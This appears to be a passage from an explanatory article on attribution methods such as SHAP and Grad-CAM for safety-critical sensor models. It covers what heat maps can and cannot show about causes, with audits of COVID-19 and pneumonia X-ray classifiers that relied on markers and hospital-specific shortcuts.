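# SHAP, Grad-CAM and other attribution methods for safety-critical sensor models, and what they show about causes

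## How SHAP and Grad-CAM work, and the claims they are asked to support

Feature attribution methods explain a trained model's output for a given input by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a sensor channel, a moment in a recording) contributed to it. People use them mainly on neural networks, which have a very large number of learned weights that nobody can interpret directly. Two of the best known methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings, and Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that count towards a chosen class.

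Many of the models people most want explained are sensor models, which are trained models whose input is a measurement. A chest X-ray classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a probability of, say, pneumonia. An engine monitor takes temperatures, pressures and vibration readings and returns a risk of failure. A steering network takes a frame from a forward-facing camera and returns an angle for the wheel. In each case the output is only a number, so a radiologist who disagrees with it, or a mechanic who has to ground an aircraft because of it, has no reasoning to examine.

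*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) identifies two decisions for which people need reasons, whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy the model at all. Accuracy on held-out data is the usual guide to deployment, but it can mislead. In one case the paper describes, patients' identification numbers correlated heavily with the label in both the training and validation data, so a model could score well using a correlation that would not hold in the clinic. In the paper's own example, a text classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy while relying on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them atheist. Such features are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the training data but have no stable link to the thing of interest. A list of the inputs that drove a prediction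 would quickly expose either shortcut.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that retina specialists could use attributions to decide borderline grades of diabetic eye disease. There is also legal pressure to explain models, although Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the EU's AI Act prescribes no particular explanation method.

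### SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners whose contributions depend on one another. Let the partners join one at a time, record how much the proceeds rise when each arrives, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this rule. The inputs are the partners, and the model's output is the thing to divide. Input *i* receives

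$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose an engine monitor uses temperature and vibration to predict the percentage risk of failure. The predicted risk is 10% with neither input known, 14% with temperature alone, 10% with vibration alone, and 24% with both. Temperature adds 4 percentage points when it comes first and 14 when it comes after vibration, so it gets the average, 9. Vibration adds nothing when it comes first and 10 points when it comes second, so it gets 5. Adding 9 and 5 points to the initial 10% gives the actual prediction of 24%.

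Together the two readings add 10 points beyond what they add separately. The rule splits those 10 points evenly, and vibration's entire score of 5 is its half. An engineer who sees only the final scores, 9 and 5, cannot tell that vibration adds nothing on its own.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given *v*, only these scores meet three conditions at once. The starting value and the scores must add up to the prediction. A missing input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. Users often cite the theorem as the reason to prefer SHAP. The proof is sound, but it does not determine which *v* to use.

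A network built for two readings cannot run on one, so a missing reading has to be replaced, and the choice of replacement determines what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as the expected output given the known inputs. The usual approximation fills the gap with values from a set of background records, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. A cruder one substitutes the average reading and runs the model once. The scores can also depend on whether the replacement values come from all the background records or only from those that resemble the known readings. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that a Shapley value is underdetermined unless *v* is specified.

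The background records also set the baseline from which the scores are measured. In the example it is 10, the average prediction when nothing is known about the engine. In a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of a reading is its weight multiplied by the difference between the reading and its average. A temperature exactly at the average therefore scores zero, however heavily the model weights temperature. Changing the background records can change the scores even when the model and the engine stay the same. If the engineer uses records from worn engines whose average predicted risk is 24, the same as our engine's, the scores must sum to zero. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first compares the engine with the fleet and the second compares it with worn engines. If a display omits the baseline, the reader has to guess which comparison it shows.

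Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of inputs. The number of combinations doubles with each input, so twenty sensors give about a million. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) describes the common ways to avoid this calculation. Kernel SHAP estimates the values for any model by a weighted regression on sampled combinations, Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees, and Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through a neural network. Basu applies Deep SHAP to a network that classifies six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the motion sensors of smartphones that 30 volunteers carried.

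### Grad-CAM

Unlike SHAP, which needs only the ability to run the model, Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network passes an image through layers of small learned filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early maps respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger structures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) turns these grids into a heat map, an attribution drawn over the image.

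1. Choose a layer, normally the last convolutional one, where the maps capture the most meaningful patterns and still keep their rough position in the image.
2. Choose a class, such as pneumonia, and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each map. This gives one weight per map.
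4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results, cell by cell.
5. Replace every negative total with zero, then enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with $A^k$ for the *k*-th feature map, *Z* for the number of cells in it and $y^c$ for the score of class *c*:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr)$$

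A network with only two feature maps, each two cells by two, is enough to show what the last step does. Suppose the gradients of the pneumonia score in the four cells of map 1 are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average to 1, and those in map 2 are −2, −1, −1 and 0, which average to −1. Map 1 therefore counts for pneumonia and map 2 against it. For one patient the maps and their weighted sum are

$$1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+(-1)\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

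The top left cell stays bright. The top right cell held evidence against pneumonia, but its −2 becomes 0. On the finished heat map, a radiologist can't distinguish that cell from the bottom left, where evidence for and against cancelled out, or from the bottom right, where neither filter found anything.

Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative cells because they developed the method on photographs that may contain both a cat and a dog. The negative cells for "cat" in such a photograph probably belong to the dog, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating the object. On an X-ray, however, a clear patch of lung is a finding in its own right. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would highlight only the top right cell, but a reader who has only the standard map would not know that anything was missing.

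Averaging loses information too. The gradient in the bottom right cell of map 1 is zero, so a small change there would not affect the score. But any activity in that cell would still appear in the heat map, because the whole map has a weight of 1. The heat map is also coarse. In VGG-16, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The smooth contours on a published heat map come from enlarging this grid to the size of the image.

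Grad-CAM can still help find faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It reached only 82% accuracy on a test set, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. When they added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The heat maps suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut, and the improvement after rebalancing is better evidence that it was.

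### Integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME

Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to fix a flaw in plain gradients. A model's output often flattens out once the evidence is strong. If the predicted risk climbs steeply as an engine heats up and then levels off near 100%, the gradient for a very hot engine is close to zero, and temperature appears not to matter. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients on the way. The attribution to input *i* is $(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))/\partial x_i\,d\alpha$, where *x* is the input, *x′* the baseline and *F* the model. In practice 20 to 300 steps are enough, and the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. On a retinal photograph the scores clustered on a few lesions, positive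 at the rim and negative in the interior. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, which they consider a natural way to represent the absence of objects. Sarpong and Commey think a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one. Air-filled lung is dark on an X-ray, and a pixel that is already black equals the black baseline, so its attribution is zero however the model uses it.

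Occlusion is the simplest and oldest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether a classifier had found the object or was relying on its surroundings. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball stayed visible the network predicted "tennis ball". The same procedure works on a monitor trace, with a flat stretch of signal in place of the square. Occlusion can mislead when two regions carry the same information, because covering either one may change the probability very little, and both will then look unimportant.

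LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, approximates the model with a simpler one that holds only near the case being explained. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to pictures that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The fit can be poor where the model is strongly non-linear, so Ribeiro and colleagues recommend estimating its quality and reporting the estimate to the user. Greying out patches also can't reveal some kinds of behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro". Lundberg and Lee showed that with one choice of weights the same regression yields Shapley values, which is how Kernel SHAP works.

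These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley rule gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance.

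### Three claims that one heat map may have to carry

Suppose a heat map colours the base of the left lung on an X-ray that the classifier has labelled as pneumonia. Readers may take the patch of colour as grounds for any of the following:

- The output depends on this part of the image.
- The model computes its answer in a certain way, for instance by detecting cloudy lung tissue.
- Whatever lies in this region causes the disease.

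Dependence is the most modest of these claims, and anyone who can run the model can test it by changing the region, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The tester has to say what the region was changed to, because erasing it, blurring it and replacing it with healthy lung are different experiments. An attribution score can't replace this comparison. In the engine example, hiding vibration lowers the risk from 24 to 14 when temperature is known and changes nothing when temperature is also unknown. Vibration's score of 5 is the average of those two changes, 10 and 0, so it doesn't match the result of either experiment.

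A claim about how the model computes its answer needs much more evidence. A different engine monitor might simply add 9 points for this temperature and 5 for this vibration reading, whatever the other input is. Its output would be 10 with neither input known, 19 with only temperature known, 15 with only vibration known, and 24 with both. Its SHAP values would be 9 and 5, the same as the earlier monitor's, even though the earlier monitor counted vibration only in combination with temperature. Integrated gradients has a related limit by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. They acknowledge that their work does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

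To test a claim about a model's computation, a researcher would have to state the supposed procedure precisely enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and then intervene inside the model. For example, if a feature map detects cloudiness, switching it off should lower the score for cloudy lungs and leave other scores mostly unchanged. A quick preliminary check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the heat map again. If the heat map hardly changes, it did not reflect what the model had learned. Passing this check proves little, since a heat map may depend on the weights and still misrepresent the computation.

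The causal claim is about the patient or the engine, so experiments on the model cannot settle it. Sensors mostly record the effects of a condition. Pneumonia clouds the lung, which changes the pixels in the image. Retouching the image until the lung looks clear will lower the classifier's score but will not treat the patient. A worn bearing makes the engine vibrate, so an accurate monitor should depend on vibration, but clamping the sensor does not repair the bearing. A steering network trained on recordings of human drivers may depend on a kerb's shadow even though no driver steered by it. The direct test is to change the suspected cause in some patients or machines, leave others alone, and compare the outcomes. Where that is impossible or unethical, an investigator needs a causal model with explicit assumptions about what influences what, so that others can dispute them.

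Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that infer causes from attribution scores. Their examples include the claims that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon" and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score. The second is wrong even as a claim about the model, for the reason the engine example showed.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

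An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to someone who knows the subject. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers habitually confuse the two, and that this is dangerous when someone acts on an explanation in the belief that it reflects the model's reasoning. Their standard of faithfulness is stricter than the one given here, because it requires an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning process, which most tests of heat maps do not check.

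Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had no connection with how the model reached any answer.

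They list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that blur the distinction. In one of its user studies, 30 people divided the credit for a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. When both symptoms are present, the Shapley rule gives each a score of 1, the average of a rise of 5 and a fall of 3. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with its rivals. This result concerns plausibility, or perhaps fairness, in a case where everyone could see the whole model. It doesn't show whether SHAP values from a network with millions of weights are faithful.

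The standard test of faithfulness is the deletion test, which ranks the inputs by attribution, removes the highest-ranked ones, and measures how far the output moves. If the ranking is good, the output should fall fast, and faster than when the same number of inputs are removed at random. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the top-ranked parts first. Neither test needs an expert's opinion. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. These figures support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its competitors, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation.

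The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as an X-ray with a grey rectangle over one lung or a vibration signal that cuts out for two seconds. The output may change because the deleted part mattered, or because the damaged input is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and turned to axioms partly because they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered data. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes the same problem for classifiers of time series, which is how most engine and patient monitors deliver their data.

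Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the deletion, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

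Hooker and colleagues propose retraining the model after each round of deletion and comparing the attribution method with random deletion. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates beat it. To show why retraining matters, the researchers used an artificial data set in which only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information, and tested a deliberately reversed ranking that put the useless inputs first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy did not drop until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

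Retraining produces a different network from the one whose explanation was in doubt, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the retrained model's accuracy is limited by the information about the label that remains in the altered data, which is a property of the data. Suppose a deployed engine monitor relies entirely on one temperature sensor while a neighbouring sensor records nearly the same values. An attribution that names the first sensor is correct, but after that sensor is deleted, a retrained monitor will use the neighbour and lose no accuracy, so the attribution will look worthless. For a hospital or an airline that wants to know about the model it has, the ordinary deletion test addresses the right question but is unreliable. Retraining is more reliable, but it answers a somewhat different question about what a new model can learn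 from the remaining data.

Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, reject deletion because it creates unfamiliar images. They instead check whether the brightest point of the heat map falls inside a region that experts have marked. This tests agreement with experts, although they present it as a measure of faithfulness. A model that relies on something outside the marked region could still have a heat map that passes. Another approach fills the deleted region with realistic content from a second, generative model, whose output then needs checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

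The cleanest way to check an attribution method is to try it on a model when the tester already knows which features the model depends on. In a version for text that Sarpong and Commey describe, the tester plants an artificial shortcut in the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and sees whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. For chest X-rays, the tester could add a small mark to every training image labelled pneumonia, verify that the pneumonia score falls when the mark is removed, and then check whether the heat map highlights the mark. A method that finds a small, sharp mark might still miss a faint difference in contrast across the whole film, so the planted shortcut has to resemble the kind that the tester fears.

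## COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers that relied on image artefacts

In 2020, dozens of papers described neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, asked whether such networks had learned to recognise the disease. Their audit, published in a journal in 2021, is probably the best example of attribution methods helping to find a real fault in medical models.

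Most of the original papers described how to build a model but did not release it. The auditors therefore followed these descriptions to build and test hundreds of variants, as they explain in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The main variant was a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network.

### Positive images from one source, negative images from another

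The first training set followed the usual design, with COVID-19 and negative images drawn largely from different sources. Every COVID-19 image came from a public collection on GitHub, which held 408 X-rays from 262 patients. Many of these X-rays had been cropped from figures in scientific papers. One American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, supplied 112,120 images, which made up nearly all the negatives. Any consistent difference between the GitHub and NIH images, medical or not, therefore predicted the label almost perfectly.

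The second set looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied the 96,270 negative images, and several supplied the 1,596 positive images, though these were from a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained on the first set scored 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish set scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first set. In both cases, the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other set.

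Shortcuts were the best explanation for this drop, because the evidence counted against two others. One was that a large network had memorised too much detail, but the AUC of smaller models fell at least as much. The other was that the two sets defined COVID-19 differently, since the images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs may have looked clear. But when the auditors counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained, with AUCs of 0.973 and 0.74. The AUCs did not show what the shortcuts were.

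### From heat map to experiment

To find the artefacts, the auditors drew heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used COVID-negative training images as baselines, so each map showed which pixels made the model score an image differently from a typical negative one.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place in the image to show the patient's left or right side. Others highlighted the edges and bottom corners of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the shoulders, or arrows found only in the GitHub images. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places other than the lungs.

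The heat maps were useful for choosing what to test. An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so an auditor who knows only that the AUC has dropped has far too many possible alterations to test. The maps narrowed the search to a few easily recognisable objects. Averaging all the images from each source also revealed that the markers differed, without any attribution method, but an auditor can't determine from an average image whether a particular network uses that difference.

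The heat maps also could not show why the network relied on a region. A highlighted shoulder might mean that the network responds to the patient's position, the brightness of the image border, or something in the bone. The auditors therefore swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the sole basis for that prediction.

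As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. In another negative patient's image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. The network still classified that image as negative, but random patches rarely had such a large effect.

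These figures come from individual images, so they show that the dependence exists but not how often it determines the classification. The auditors also ran a deletion test on 100 images, but the text and the figure in their supplement give opposite directions for the change in output, so the edits are better evidence.

### What the generated images and outside hospitals added

Heat maps and hand edits can miss a difference that nobody notices. To search more widely, DeGrave and colleagues trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The changes the networks still made were candidates for what separated the two groups.

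The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the data contained signs of the disease. They also added and removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the new class. This confirmed that the classifiers used something the generators had changed, but the test could not show which change mattered because lungs, markers and borders changed together. The marker swap was more informative because it changed only the markers.

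Testing at other hospitals measured how much performance depended on shortcuts that failed there, but it could not detect shortcuts that still worked. In both data sets, women made up a smaller share of the COVID-positive images than of the negative ones. The shares were 35.8% of the positive GitHub images and 43.5% of the negative NIH images in the first set, and 43.2% and 50.9% in the Spanish set. The auditors found that networks can determine a patient's sex from an X-ray even at a new hospital. A classifier that scored men slightly higher would therefore perform slightly better on both sets without detecting any disease. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in the two sets.

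DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They infer this because half of the performance disappeared and some of the rest may have come from shared shortcuts, but no experiment measured the proportion directly. It is easier to defend their advice that each hospital supply both positive and negative images, so that recognising the hospital no longer reveals the diagnosis.

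### Networks that recognised the hospital

An earlier study of pneumonia showed how much a network can gain by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the combined set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

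The network could easily have learned such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

The researchers then tested the explanation by changing the training data. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the combined score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but this is still stronger evidence than a heat map about where the shortcut came from, because the researchers set the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals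 and observed what the network learned.

Zech and colleagues also made heat maps of the network that identified the hospital. They divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The metal laterality marker was especially influential, but it stood out on the map only after the researchers had subtracted the average signal from the whole image. Most of the other regions would still have identified the hospital with the marker covered, but a reader of the adjusted map could easily conclude that covering it would solve the problem.

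### Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a problem before they drew a heat map, and they could recognise a misplaced letter on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in which an engineer receives a finished model and does not know what might be wrong with it.

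They used X-rays of hands to be sorted into five stages of bone development, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of dogs. In each case they planted a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background in the training images of one class only. They then added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class trained with the signal, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. For a model to count as normal, less than 10% had to switch for every signal.

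This gave them models with a known fault, and they could compare heat maps from four gradient methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They did not test Grad-CAM or SHAP. The table gives the range of similarity scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

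| Heat maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, against an ideal map of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row is encouraging for tags, because someone who suspects the tag and examines images that contain it will probably see it highlighted. They would learn almost nothing about the blur, even though the model depended on it just as surely.

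But the methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for the normal model, which hardly used it. On tagged images, that model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of the tag. Of the four methods, guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag in the faulty model and the most likely to highlight it in the normal one, perhaps because it picks out sharp edges whatever the model has learned. A highlighted letter on a COVID-19 X-ray could have been such a false alarm, but the marker swap ruled that out.

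Adebayo and colleagues take the second row as evidence that the maps give no warning when the engineer has only clean images. The scores support this less clearly than Adebayo and colleagues suggest, because for three of the four methods the two models' maps did differ in the tag experiment, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer with one model would have no normal model to compare it with, and so couldn't tell that its maps were unusual. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts.

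The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, and a control group saw only the predictions. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with heat maps and 4 without. The heat maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough for most to reject the model. Warning people about shortcuts changed neither median.

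Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Its members had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV can test for the hospital tag only if someone has already thought of it.

### Shortcuts with no location

A heat map divides a score among pixels, so it shows a shortcut best when the shortcut is confined to a small area. Suppose a 10-by-10-pixel marker raises a COVID-19 score by 5 points, and a slight difference in brightness across the whole X-ray also raises it by 5. If each contribution is divided equally among the pixels involved, the marker adds 0.05 per pixel, while the brightness difference adds about 0.0001 per pixel on a 224-by-224 image. If the colour scale runs up to the highest value, the marker stands out and the brightness difference is invisible,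 although both raise the score by the same amount.

Shortcuts of this second kind occur in real hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so the colour scheme was correlated with the diagnosis.

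*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more direct way to look for such differences. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one property, such as sharpness. If it can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. It can rule out only shortcuts based on properties for which someone has built a detective.

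A heat map centred on the lungs is therefore weak reassurance. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 classifiers still learned to tell data sources apart after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images, measured the effect on performance, and found strong signs that chest X-ray models used irrelevant regions. It found no such signs in glaucoma models, but the researchers warn that such a model could focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

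### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly confirmed this division between visible and invisible shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) calls for methods that can locate shortcuts even when humans cannot see the signal. *RoentMod* (2025) acknowledges that heat maps can find visible shortcuts but criticises the need for experts to review large numbers of maps. It proposes a generative model that edits X-rays instead. Shortcuts may also spread more easily now, because a shortcut in a large pre-trained model can pass to the many diagnostic models built on it, as *SHORTKIT-ML* points out.

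Practice has been slower to change. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP dominated, and that many of the high accuracies came from internal tests. One of the studies reported 99% accuracy on X-rays from a version of COVIDx and gave explanations from LIME, SHAP and two forms of Grad-CAM. None of those explanations is well suited to showing whether the model used sharpness or contrast.

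Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether heat maps can flag individual mistakes when a model is used at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, they trained two types of network, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on NIH images and tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heat map, they calculated how concentrated the attribution was on the chest. A score of 1 means it was no more concentrated there than if it were spread evenly over the picture.

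The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps nearly always scored well on this measure, with fewer than 3% of the findings it reported scoring below 1. Yet between 47% and 64% of all the findings it reported were wrong, depending on the site. Confidence, measured simply as the distance between the model's output score and its decision threshold, was usually better than the heat map score at identifying the wrong findings. Adding the heat map score to an error detector that already used confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01 for either model.

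With confidence taken into account, the DenseNet's findings at the NIH were slightly more likely to be wrong when their heat maps were more concentrated. In Hanoi, such findings were more likely to be right, so an error detector tuned at the NIH performed worse in Hanoi with the heat map score than without it. Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a single number, and a radiologist might notice things that are not reflected in this number. But their result rules out having a hospital automatically trust a prediction because its heat map falls on the chest.

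## Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

Chapagai and colleagues scored a heat map by how much of it fell on the chest. A radiologist would want it to fall on the disease, and checking that requires X-rays on which experts have outlined the disease. CheXlocalize, a Stanford data set, provides these outlines. The Stanford team used them to test seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients.

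Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as enlarged hearts, lung lesions, and devices like pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two served as a human benchmark. Without that benchmark, a low score for a heat map might mean only that the finding has no clear edge. The classifiers were trained on labels for whole images, without any outlines.

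The team scored each map in two ways:

- Overlap, or intersection over union, first turns the heat map into a region by keeping only the pixels above a cut-off. It then divides the area that the region and the outline share by the area that either of them covers. If a lesion covers 100 pixels, the region covers 300, and they share 80, the overlap is 80/320, or 0.25.
- The hit rate uses only the brightest pixel of the map, and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the outline. The map in the example could score a hit in spite of its low overlap.

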